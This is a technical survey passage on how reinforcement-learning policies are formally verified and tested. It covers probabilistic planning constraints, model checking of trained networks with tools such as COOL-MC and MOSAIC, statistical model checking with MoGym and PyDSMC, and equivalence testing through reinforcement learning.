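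- With the first option, the agent is safe with probability 1/2. Otherwise it enters a state where its chance of avoiding an accident is 1/2. Overall, it avoids an accident with probability 3/4.
- With the second option, it avoids an accident with probability 2/3, and until the outcome is decided its chance of doing so never falls below 2/3.

The formula requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent never enters a state where its chance of avoiding an accident is below 7/12. The first option achieves this with probability only 1/2, because the intermediate state is too dangerous. The second achieves it with probability 2/3. The first option therefore fails the requirement even though it leads to fewer accidents than the second, which passes.

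Ohlmann and colleagues search for a suitable policy by attaching claims to each state about which parts of the formula hold there and lower bounds on the relevant probabilities. If the claims for neighbouring states satisfy simple inequalities everywhere the policy can lead, the whole formula holds. The algorithm starts from states where the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty and works outwards, so every claim it produces comes with a policy that makes it true.

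The algorithm finds a suitable policy if one exists that would still satisfy the formula under slightly stricter probability bounds. Without this margin, it might never finish. It handles only a part of PCTL that excludes "or", "next" and requirements to reach a goal eventually. For full PCTL, the problem is undecidable when policies may depend on the whole history, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a suitable policy exists.

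The algorithm was tested on grids of 7 × 7 and 9 × 10 cells with slippery ground. On the smaller grid, the best policy again had a higher overall accident risk than the alternative but entered high-risk states less often.

This is planning rather than learning, because the algorithm needs a complete and correct model. A learning agent could start with the resulting policy, but any changes it made to the policy to earn more reward would have to be checked too.

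### Verifying an abstract plan first

A complete model can be too large to check, and often nobody has one. In 2017, *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, by Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, introduced a method that verifies a plan in a small, abstract model and lets the agent learn the details.

In one task, an agent collects flags in a building where security cameras watch some of the doorways. It must reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. The detailed MDP has 14,976 states, while the abstract one has only 448 because it records just the current room or hall and the flags collected so far.

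Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 abstract policies at random and checked them with PRISM. Only 14 met both requirements. They selected three of these with different tradeoffs between safety and flags, and removed every action that would take the agent into a room its abstract policy did not allow. The agent still had to learn where the flags were and how to pass the cameras.

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward |
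|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The unrestricted agent did not meet the safety requirement even after 20 million training episodes. The restricted agents needed 100,000 episodes, and the one with policy C was safer and more successful.

However, the restrictions do not make training safe. The abstract model uses the detection probability for the best part of each doorway, where the camera can hardly see the agent. At two of the doorways, this probability is 5% per crossing, compared with 15% in full view. Over four crossings of these doorways, an agent escapes detection with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81 if it has learned the best spots, but only 0.85⁴ = 0.52 if it always crosses in full view. Mason and colleagues therefore assume the agent trains for long enough to find an optimal policy. Riley later extended the approach to several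 agents.

### Practising on counterexamples

If a policy fails a check, the model checker can produce a counterexample. For a probability bound, this is a small part of the model that already contains enough bad behaviour to exceed the bound. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use counterexamples as training exercises. Their agent starts without any knowledge of the environment and alternates between two phases:

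1. The agent explores the real environment while a statistical test monitors how often it reaches an unsafe state. If the rate is probably above the limit λ, exploration stops.
2. The program builds a small abstract MDP from everything the agent has experienced so far, grouping similar states into boxes. Every unsafe state that the agent has visited must be in an unsafe box.
3. A model checker generates several counterexamples to the requirement P≤λ [ F unsafe ] from this MDP.
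4. The agent practises in simulations of these counterexamples, which replay steps that it took earlier. It receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and the penalty also lowers its estimates for the actions that led there. Then it returns to the real environment.

The results for four navigation tasks, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Task | Required safety rate | Safety rate without / with counterexamples | Reward without / with counterexamples |
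|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 0.80 | 0.299 / 0.572 | 0.924 / 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 0.65 | 0.339 / 0.443 | 0.55 / 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 0.80 | 0.548 / 0.687 | 0.753 / 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 0.80 | 0.681 / 0.775 | 0.947 / 0.86 |

The safety rate rose by an average of 40.3% relative to ordinary learning, which corresponds to about 29% fewer violations. All the rates in the table are still below the required rates, although the agent in the discrete grid passed its target as training continued. Reward fell only in the Mars rover task, and the loss was small.

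The method does not guarantee safety during training, because it never removes any of the agent's actions and the agent has to visit an unsafe state before it can learn to avoid it. Ji and Filieri show that learning eventually converges to a policy that has the highest reward and meets the requirement, but only if such a policy exists, so the result does not apply when every policy with the highest reward is unsafe. A wrong abstract model does less harm here than in a shield, because it leads to poor training exercises rather than a false guarantee.

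### Putting the learned plan back into the model

A learned policy can also make a large model small enough to check. Gu, Enoiu and colleagues present a version of this idea, called MCRL, in *Combining Model Checking and Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Mission Planning of Autonomous Agents*. They apply it to a quarry where autonomous trucks and a wheel loader have to move stones without blocking one another.

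Their models are timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. The automata run in parallel and synchronise by handshake, like processes in CCS. A task can take any time between a minimum and a maximum, and the models assign no probabilities to these durations.

MCRL first simulates the model many times at random. Runs that finish all the tasks earn a reward, which is larger for faster runs, and runs that end in deadlock receive a penalty. Q-learning turns these runs into a table of values for each agent. A new automaton, the conductor, then looks up the best action in the table and sends it to the agent's automaton. This rules out most of the behaviour the original model allowed, so the model checker has far fewer states to explore.

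The checker can then prove, for example, that the agents always finish their work, that no two are ever in the same place at once, and that an agent with a low battery reaches the charging point in time. These proofs hold for every combination of durations within the limits.

MCRL handled six agents, the largest number that Gu and colleagues tried. Their earlier method, which searches the whole model for a plan, ran out of memory with five agents, and the tool UPPAAL STRATEGO ran out with three. With four agents, the earlier method took more than five hours, while MCRL took about three minutes.

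All the trial and error takes place in simulation, so training puts no real truck at risk. The guarantee comes only from the final check. If that check fails, MCRL, unlike Ji and Filieri's method, cannot automatically use the failure for further learning. The check can also fail when the task is possible, because MCRL can miss a valid plan if it runs too few simulations. The proof assumes that another part of the system avoids moving obstacles.

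In a later version, *Probabilistic Mission Planning and Analysis for Multi-agent Systems*, Gu, Enoiu and colleagues add probabilities for delays, including those caused by pedestrians. They check the plans by statistical model checking, so the results are now estimates from simulated runs rather than proofs. In a quarry with four agents, the estimated probability of meeting each requirement was above 99.8%. With a single truck, the plan normally used the crusher closer to the truck's destination, but when the model contained many slow pedestrians near that crusher, the new plan usually sent the truck to the other one.

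## How is a trained policy checked against a model?

A trained policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how often it will break a rule. Given a formal model of the environment, a program can combine the network with the model and calculate that frequency. The calculation can be exact when the model has finitely many states. The exact tools described below take MDPs written in PRISM's language, not CSP or CCS terms.

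### Running the network in every state it reaches

A fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (2022) introduced a tool of the same name that builds this chain by running the network in each state the agent can reach. In outline, the procedure is:

```
build(s):
    if s is already in the chain: return
    add s to the chain
    if the property is already settled in s: return
    a = action that the network picks in s
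    for each s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0:
        add the transition s → s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a)
        build(s′)
```

The program calls *build* on the initial state and follows only the actions that the network selects. It then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm.

In the PRISM model of the road-crossing robot, 12 states are reachable under some policy. If a network makes the robot go after a clear reading and wait otherwise, its chain has only nine states. For example, the chain leaves out the crash after a car reading, because the robot never goes after that reading. For this chain, Storm would compute the same crash probability as before, about 1.3%.

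The network must receive only what the real agent would observe. The robot's network receives the sensor reading, while the chain's state also records whether a car is actually there. The hidden state therefore does not complicate the check, as long as the network has no memory.

This method works for any network architecture because the program uses only the network's output. The number of layers affects only how long each run of the network takes. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use a language model as the policy. Their program describes each state in a prompt and reads the action from the reply, with fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

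The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states the policy reaches, since the program runs the network once in each state and lists the possible next states. The method needs a finite number of states and actions, and the policy must depend only on the current observation. A modeller can add a limited memory to the state, but this makes the model larger.

A chain built this way can also be checked for refinement against a specification process. The construction only requires a way to list the possible next states, so it should work for PCSP# models too, although COOL-MC does not accept them.

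### How large can the model be?

The first version of COOL-MC ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the collision task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Task | States in the whole model | States in the chain | Time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 | falls into the water with probability 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | never runs out of fuel |
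| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,332 | first collision after 471 steps on average |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 4,223 | first collision after 546 steps on average |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed | none |

The trained taxi stays on a few routes, so its chain is small. In the collision task, the policy hardly reduces the number of states, because the agent and the obstacles can still reach every combination of cells (100³, or one million, on the 10 × 10 grid). But the chain has only about a quarter as many transitions as the whole model, because it keeps one of the four actions in each state. Storm could therefore check the chain for the 10 × 10 grid, although it ran out of memory on the whole model. On the 12 × 12 grid, the program took almost two hours to build the chain, and the check then failed.

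Three studies from 2026 apply the tool to more practical problems:

| Problem | States: whole model / chain | Transitions: whole model / chain | Learned policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating sepsis | 717 / 717 | 112,821 / 35,045 | survival 0.8751 | survival 0.8751 |
| Ordering blood platelets | 1,684,220 / 5,209 | 20,369,593 / 41,987 | stock runs out: 0.029 | stock runs out: 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
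| Maintaining three bridges | 156,579 / 27,856 | 50,915,203 / 227,468 | a bridge fails: 0.0355 | a bridge fails: 0 |

The platelet study, *COOL-MC* (2026), shows the largest reduction. The blood bank can hold many combinations of fresh and old stock, but it reaches only a small fraction of them under the network's orders. The probability in the table covers 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day. Storm can also check more detailed properties of the chain. For example, the probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units is 0.015, so about half of all shortages come without that warning.

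In the bridge study, *COOL-MC* (2026), the size of the chain depends on the property being checked. The chain for checking whether a bridge ever fails has 27,856 states and took 51 seconds to build and check. Checking whether a bridge ever reaches poor condition takes only 5,174 states, because the program stops exploring as soon as a bridge reaches that condition.

Choudhary and colleagues built a benchmark sepsis model from about 17,000 patient records, and Gross (2026) translated it into PRISM's language in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The learned policy is optimal in this model, as expected, because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training. However, the network relies mostly on the previous dose of fluids, which was its most important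 input in 93.4% of states. The survival probability alone would not have revealed this reliance, which Gross warns may not work outside the model.

Storm solved all three of these models completely, and the last column of the table gives the results. No learned policy was better than the exact solution, and the one for platelets was far worse. The method is more useful when the model is too large to solve but the policy reaches few of its states. The 2026 studies do not test this case, and their chains are much smaller than the largest from 2022. If even the chain is too large, a modeller can try to replace the model with a smaller equivalent one, or estimate the probability from sampled runs, as MoGym does.

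### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce policies that choose actions at random. The 2022 version of COOL-MC checked such a policy as if it always took its most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead includes every action to which the policy gives a probability above zero and weights that action's transitions by that probability, as in the formula for random policies given earlier.

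| Game and property | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

The shortcut gave the right answer in two games and the worst possible answer, 1, in the third, Crazy Climber. Because the property has no time limit, even a tiny recurring risk eventually leads to a collision, so a result of 1 does not mean that the policy is very risky.

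The method also has much less of an advantage for random policies, because their networks usually give every action at least a small probability. In all three games, the chain had as many states as the whole model. Building the chain takes most of the time. Without a network, Storm needed only 0.4 seconds to build and check the whole Crazy Climber model.

### Teams of agents

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checks several agents that take turns by adding a variable to the model that records whose turn it is. In each state, the program runs the current agent's network, and the rest of the construction stays the same. Each agent's actions come from its own network, so the result does not include the unrealistic coordination that a single scheduler could produce.

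In one test, each agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one riskier than the other. Checking the whole model worked for up to 23 agents, when the model had about 100 million states. The new method handled 100 agents in 296 seconds and showed that the first agent never loses. But the chain for 100 agents has only 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state has only one possible next state. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

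A battle between two Pokémon was much harder to check because most attacks involve chance. The check of a full battle did not finish within 24 hours, but Gross could check the end of a battle, with 20 hit points and one healing potion left. The chain had 6,720 states and took 401 seconds, while the whole model ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. The first agent used its potion with probability 0.65.

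In these experiments, every agent observes the full state of the game. The method also considers only each agent's most probable action, so its results for random policies can be as wrong as the shortcut's were in Crazy Climber.

### Continuous states

The angle and speed of a pendulum can take infinitely many values, so no program can run the network in every state. A program can instead calculate which outputs the network can produce anywhere in a region. Running the network at a few points in each region would prove nothing about the points in between.

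In 2020, Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called MOSAIC that does this for policies without randomness. The randomness comes from faults in the controller, such as an action that the machine sometimes carries out twice. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It covers the initial states with boxes. A box is a range of values for each variable, such as an angle between 0 and 0.1 and a speed between −0.2 and 0.
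2. For each box and each action, it calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole box. The bounds may show that the network always takes the action there, or never does. If they show neither, the algorithm cuts the box in half and tries again.
3. For each resulting piece, it calculates a new box that contains every state to which the action could lead, including after a fault.
4. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If a box contains any unsafe state, the whole box counts as a failure.

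The result is a finite MDP whose states are boxes. A box does not specify which of its pieces contains the real state, so the choice of piece is nondeterministic in the MDP. A model checker then computes the highest probability of failure over all ways of resolving these choices.

This number cannot be lower than the real probability, because one possible scheduler always picks the piece that contains the real state. Under this scheduler, each real run has a matching run through the boxes with the same probability, and the matching run fails whenever the real run does. The maximum over all schedulers is therefore at least the real probability.

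Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons each. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The algorithm could analyze seven steps ahead. For the pendulum, the analysis took about 50 minutes, and the MDP grew to about 225,000 states after the algorithm split the riskiest initial boxes further. The cart took about 30 minutes and required up to 75,000 states. In both cases, the algorithm found regions of initial states in which the risk of failure was zero or close to it.

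### Random policies in continuous spaces

A probabilistic policy can have different action probabilities at every point in a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities, which turns the MDP into an *interval MDP*.

The network calculates a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that in some region the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating between 0 and 1. Braking is most likely when its score is 2 and the other score is 0:

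```
highest probability of braking = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88
lowest probability of braking  = e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.50
```

The difference is 0.38. If the user allows a difference of at most 0.33, the program splits the region and recalculates. To find the highest and lowest scores, it translates the whole network into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden neuron. Unlike the exact method, this approach depends on the network's structure and becomes slow for large networks. The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

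In one experiment, a car follows another and must not hit it within seven steps. The settings of the analysis had a large effect on the bound:

| Shape of the regions | Allowed spread | Reuses earlier regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

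"Reuses earlier regions" means that when a new region lies inside an earlier one, the program continues from the earlier one, which saves time but includes extra states. If the requirement were a failure probability of at most 10%, the last two rows would prove that the car meets it. The first two would be inconclusive because the analysis was too coarse, and would not show that the car is unsafe. The exact method avoids this problem because it calculates the probability itself.

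In an easier case, a bouncing ball, the program proved that a controller is certain to keep the ball bouncing for 20 steps. For an inverted pendulum, it took about 70 minutes to reach six steps, with a bound of 0.057.

### Why the bounds loosen with the horizon

The real risk of failure can only grow with the number of steps, but the upper bound often grows faster because errors accumulate.

One error comes from the shape of the regions. Suppose the possible combinations of position and speed start as a square with sides of length 1, and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. After the first step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides of length √2. The second step rotates this larger box, so the upright box around it has sides of length 2. After seven steps the sides are about 11.3 and the area is 128, although the states that can occur still cover an area of 1. A bigger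 box is more likely to include an unsafe state. Octagons help because they can have slanted sides, and in this example they would fit the rotated square exactly.

Another error comes from the probability ranges. Suppose that the chance of a fatal action lies between 1% and 5% in every region, and that along the real path it is always 1%. The bound assumes 5% at each step:

| Steps | Real probability of failure | Upper bound |
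|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The scheduler adds to this by choosing the worst piece of each region at every step, even if no real run passes through all of those pieces. Smaller regions reduce all three errors, but the number of regions can multiply with each step, so the horizons in these experiments are short.

### What a positive result proves

For the blood bank, the check proves, up to the model checker's numerical precision, that this network with its present weights lets the stock run out within 200 steps with probability 0.029 in this PRISM model, from the model's initial state. The result may not hold if any part of this statement changes.

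The policy includes the code around the network. In the bridge study, the network sometimes picks repairs that exceed the budget, and the program substitutes the first affordable option on a fixed list. The calculated risk applies to the network together with this rule. For a language model, the policy also includes the wording of the prompt and the program that parses the reply.

Every probability comes from the model. The designer of the bridge model made up many of its decay rates, so the 3.55% failure risk is not an estimate for any real bridge. If the agent trained in a separate simulator, COOL-MC does not check that the simulator matches the formal model.

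The initial states limit what the check covers. The platelet chain contains 0.3% of the model's states, and the program never ran the network in the others. If a delivery error put the blood bank into one of those other states, the result would no longer apply. The bridge model starts each bridge at random in one of three good conditions, so the computed risk is an average over 27 starting points, and the risk from some of them may be higher. The methods for continuous states are stronger because their bounds hold for every initial state in a region.

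The property includes a time limit, and the resulting probability depends on it. Between 150 and 400 steps, the probability that the platelets run out rises by about 11% on average for every 25 additional steps. A low probability of running out does not rule out other problems, such as too much stock, which needs a separate check.

### What further training changes

Further training changes the weights, so the earlier result may no longer hold. If two actions have almost the same score in some state, a tiny update can reverse their order. The agent may then enter states that the earlier chain did not contain.

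The size of a change to the policy does not reliably predict its effect on safety. In the platelet study, replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 affected 11.8% of the states in the chain but left the risk almost unchanged, at 0.0287. Setting the weights for one input, the amount of freshest stock, to zero increased the risk by more than 1,000%, to about one in three.

If an updated deterministic policy picks the same action as before in every state of the old chain, the new chain is identical and the old result still holds. Checking this takes only one run of the network per state. If any action differs, the program has to rebuild at least part of the chain. Almost any update to a random policy changes the transition probabilities, so the program has to repeat the calculation.

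COOL-MC can check the network at any stage of training. This is practical when a check takes 51 seconds, as for the bridges, but less so when it takes 70 minutes, as on the 11 × 11 grid. An agent that keeps learning while in use would need a new check after every update.

A designer can also check a set of permitted actions for each state instead of a single action. *COOL-MC* calls this a permissive policy and uses it for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. For example, the taxi may take any action that its network would choose at a fuel level of 8, 9 or 10. The result is a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of failure. The highest is an upper bound for every policy that uses only the permitted actions, so it remains valid during further training if a shield blocks all other actions.

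## What can be shown from samples alone?

Exact checking requires a formal model and enough memory for every state that the policy can reach. If the model is too large, or if the environment exists only as a simulator or a physical machine, a tester can run the agent many times and count how often it breaks a rule. Statistical model checking uses these counts to estimate the probability that a property holds, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. The number of runs required depends on the desired precision and confidence, not on the number of states in the model.

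### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that an agent fails with probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest remaining value is

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

For 300 runs, this gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure probability. A bound of one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs per second can do this in 50 minutes, but a physical robot that takes a minute per run would have to operate without a break for 5.7 years.

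If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The tester would have needed 473 runs with only one failure to keep it at 1%.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular agent is safe. An agent whose failure probability is 1% or more passes a test of 300 runs at most 5% of the time. The crossing robot with the policy Trusting, which crashes in 1.3% of its attempts, would pass about 2% of the time. The difference matters when a developer tests many policies and keeps one that passed. If 20 policies each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again with new runs.

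If failures do occur, the tester usually wants an estimate with a margin of error on both sides. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) gives a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. To get within ε of the true probability, except with probability δ, it is enough to perform

```
k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

runs. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes 18,445 runs, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many. The formula is wasteful for rare failures, since a margin of one in a million would take 1.8 trillion runs.

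A formal model can help with rare failures. Suppose a crash happens only after a certain fault with a probability of one in a million. The tester can raise the fault's probability to one in ten in the simulation and count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. A few hundred runs then contain dozens of crashes. The method requires knowing the fault's original probability and being able to change it, which an ordinary simulator may not allow.

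### Training and testing on one model

MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, trains an agent in a JANI model and then tests it on the same model. The model describes an MDP rather than a CSP or CCS term. The agent controls one of the model's automata and must reach a goal state while avoiding bad states. MoGym turns this requirement into rewards for training. To test the trained agent, the statistical model checker *modes* simulates the model and uses the trained network to choose the agent's actions.

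A simulation has to resolve every choice, so if another automaton still has several options, MoGym picks one uniformly at random and warns the user. The resulting estimate can be well above the worst case. Suppose the automaton has two options, and the agent always reaches its goal after the first but reaches it with probability 0.2 after the second. MoGym would estimate a probability of about 0.6, whereas an exact checker would report the guaranteed minimum, 0.2.

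Because the environment is a formal model, an exact checker can also calculate how well the best possible policy would do:

| Task | Training time | Best learned policy reaches the goal | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a city | 1 minute | 86.57% | 86.45% |
| Racetrack | 22 minutes | 97.30% | 99.99% |

The learned driver seems to beat the best possible one only because its figure is an estimate with a margin of one percentage point.

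MoGym's developers tested the policy after every 1,000 training episodes. The average reward during training became quite stable, but the probability of reaching the goal kept rising and falling. Some Racetrack policies were nearly optimal and others reached the goal only about 20% of the time, but it was impossible to tell which were which from the training rewards.

Training failed on two other models, one of elevators and one of a network protocol. The developers suspect that the actions caused the failures. In these models, as in process algebras, many actions exist mainly to synchronise components, so a learner faces many actions that are not meaningful decisions. An environment written in CSP could cause the same problem if the agent had to choose among all its events.

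### Testing agents in ordinary simulators

Most reinforcement-learning environments are simulation programs without a formal model. Many use Gymnasium, a standard interface with two main functions. *Reset* starts a new episode, and *step* carries out an action and returns an observation, a reward and signals that show whether the episode has ended. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool of the same name that applies statistical model checking to any environment with this interface.

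PyDSMC offers both *sound* and standard statistical methods, and uses the standard ones by default. Sound methods guarantee the stated confidence whatever the true value is. Standard methods assume that averages approximately follow a bell curve. They need fewer runs but achieve the stated confidence only on average over many possible true values.

Gros and colleagues tested agents in eight environments. Some of their results were:

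| Environment and property | Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Runs until precise enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with moving obstacles: reaches the goal | standard | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.49 | 2,000 |
| Grid with moving obstacles: collides | standard | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 | 1,000 |
| Grid with moving obstacles: discounted reward | sound | 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 249,000 |
| Driving in traffic: crashes into a wall | standard | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 1,000 |
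| Breakout (video game): discounted reward | sound | 1.55 | 1.52 to 13.28 | stopped at 10,000 |

The grid agent shows why several properties are worth testing, since it would meet a specification that only forbids collisions. It almost never collides, but it reaches the goal in only half its runs, and its episodes are long. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stands still until time runs out.

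The collision interval has zero width because of a weakness in the standard method, so it does not prove safety. The method calculates the width from the variation between runs, which is zero whenever no run contains a collision, regardless of the number of runs. By the calculation above, 1,000 runs without a collision show only that the probability is below 0.3%. If the true probability were 0.1%, 37% of tests with 1,000 runs would contain no collision and produce the incorrect interval from 0 to 0, although the method is supposed to be wrong only 5% of the time. For probabilities, PyDSMC also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is sound and took about twice as many runs in the experiments.

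The Breakout interval has the opposite problem, because its upper limit is far above anything the data suggest. A game can earn up to 864 points, and after 10,000 runs the sound method cannot rule out that another 1.4% of games reach this maximum, which would add almost 12 points to the average. If the largest possible reward is unknown, no sound method is available. This difficulty does not affect safety properties such as "the agent never collides", because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

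PyDSMC accepts any function of a run as a property, so a designer could use it to check runs against a specification process. The function would translate each run into events and fail the run as soon as the process did not permit its trace. For the crossing robot, this test would give a figure of about 77% for the runs under Trusting that conform to Rule, in agreement with the exact calculation. But the test can use only what the interface returns, so it cannot count a dangerous event that the simulator does not signal. In the grid world, for instance, PyDSMC recognises a collision by the reward of −1 in the last step.

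Without a formal model, a tester also cannot compare an agent with the best possible policy. The grid agent's 49% success rate could be poor or close to optimal, and more runs of the same agent would not show which. Sampling cannot prove that an event is impossible, or find the worst case over choices that the simulator makes in some fixed but unknown way.

### Reinforcement learning as a tester

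Statistical model checking tests one fixed policy. A tester may also want to know whether a whole system behaves like its specification, whatever actions its partner chooses. For example, if an agent trained in a fast simulator but the exact check used a separate formal model, the check's result is relevant only if the simulator and the model behave alike. *Trace equivalence characterization through reinforcement learning* (Desharnais, Laviolette and colleagues, 2006) proposed training a learner to find differences between two such systems.

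The systems are labelled Markov processes, reactive models that can also refuse an action. Two processes are trace-equivalent here if every sequence of actions succeeds with the same probability in both. This is stricter than having the same set of traces.

Zhioua (2008), in *Stochastic Systems Divergence Through Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method as a game with three processes: the implementation, the specification and a copy of the specification. The learner needs no knowledge of how they work inside. An episode proceeds as follows:

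1. The learner chooses an action and predicts whether the specification will perform or refuse it.
2. All three processes receive the action.
3. If the prediction was correct, the learner gains a point if the implementation responded differently from the specification, and loses a point if the copy did. If the prediction was wrong, it gets nothing.
4. If all three processes performed the action, the game continues from their new states. Otherwise the episode ends.

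The copy is necessary because a random process can respond differently to the same action on different runs. Without the copy, the learner could earn points from two identical processes by choosing actions with very uncertain results.

The prediction solves a less obvious problem. Suppose there is only one action, which the specification performs with probability p and the implementation with probability q. Without a prediction, the expected reward would be (q − p)(1 − 2p). This is zero whenever p is 0.5, even if q is very different, and it can also be negative. With the prediction, the learner has two options:

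```
predict "performs":   p · (p − q)
predict "refuses":    (1 − p) · (q − p)
```

If p and q differ, exactly one of these two values is positive, so the learner can always earn a positive reward. Some examples:

| p | q | Predict "performs" | Predict "refuses" | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
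| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For longer tests, the game is an MDP whose states are the sequences of actions so far. The highest expected reward is called the *divergence* between the implementation and the specification. Zhioua proves that the divergence is never negative and that it is zero exactly when the two are trace-equivalent. The best policy is also a test that exposes the difference, so a developer can see where to look for the fault.

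The size of the divergence is harder to interpret. The implementation's probability is wrong by 0.1 in both the second and third rows of the table, but one divergence is nine times the other. A divergence of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the systems behave differently in 1% of runs.

In *Application of Reinforcement learning algorithms to software verification*, Moturu (2006) tried the method on two small processes with a known divergence of 0.132. Q-learning's estimates averaged between 0.132 and 0.133 over 100 repetitions. One of the best tests was to request *a*, *a* and *b*, and to predict that the specification would perform the first two and refuse the third.

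The method can only test equivalences that show up in interaction. According to Desharnais, Laviolette and Zhioua, in *Testing probabilistic equivalence through Reinforcement Learning*, trace equivalence can be tested this way but bisimulation, the standard equivalence for interacting processes, cannot. Their earlier paper of the same title introduced a family of testable equivalences that starts with trace equivalence and includes stricter ones, all weaker than bisimulation.

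### Why finding no difference proves little

If the learner finds a test with a positive expected reward, the tester can repeat that test many times and confirm the difference with high confidence. The expected reward of any test is a lower bound on the divergence. An upper bound would require knowing that no other test has a higher expected reward, and Zhioua found no practical way to compute one.

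The estimates do not reach zero even for equivalent processes. In Moturu's experiments, they averaged 0.011 after 10,000 episodes and 0.006 after 100,000. A tester cannot tell whether such a value is noise or a small real difference.

Zhioua tested the method on nine randomly generated processes with between 17 and 944 states. Each implementation was a copy of the specification with one transition redirected to a different state. The method confirmed the difference in seven cases, including a process with 519 states after ten million episodes. It failed on the largest process even after 100 million episodes, and on a process with only 24 states, where the altered state was extremely hard to reach.

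The game makes deep faults especially hard to find, because an episode continues only if all three processes perform the action. If each process performs each action with probability 0.5, an episode has a one in eight chance of surviving each step, and only about one in a billion gets past ten steps. The number of possible tests also grows exponentially with length. With five actions there are almost ten million sequences of length ten, and if only one of them exposes the fault, the learner has no partial successes to guide it.

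### Models learned from data

If no formal model exists, a program can try to build one from observed runs. Automata learning does this for systems with internal states. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) uses it to give agents memory in partially observable environments, to build shields for safe training, and to compare trained agents. The methods also cover random environments with continuous observations.

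A program can start with a tree of all the recorded runs, in which every history has its own state, and then merge states if the behaviour that follows them looks the same. If the environment is random, this comparison requires a statistical test. Suppose a robot slipped once in 20 attempts after one history and three times in 20 after another. The difference could easily be chance, so the program would probably merge the two states. If the real probabilities are 5% and 15%, the model loses a difference that may matter for safety.

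In another approach, the program chooses its own experiments. It builds a model, searches for a run on which the model and the system disagree, and uses that run to improve the model. It stops when the search finds no further disagreement. If the system can only be run, the search may have missed a difference, which is also the weakness of the equivalence game.

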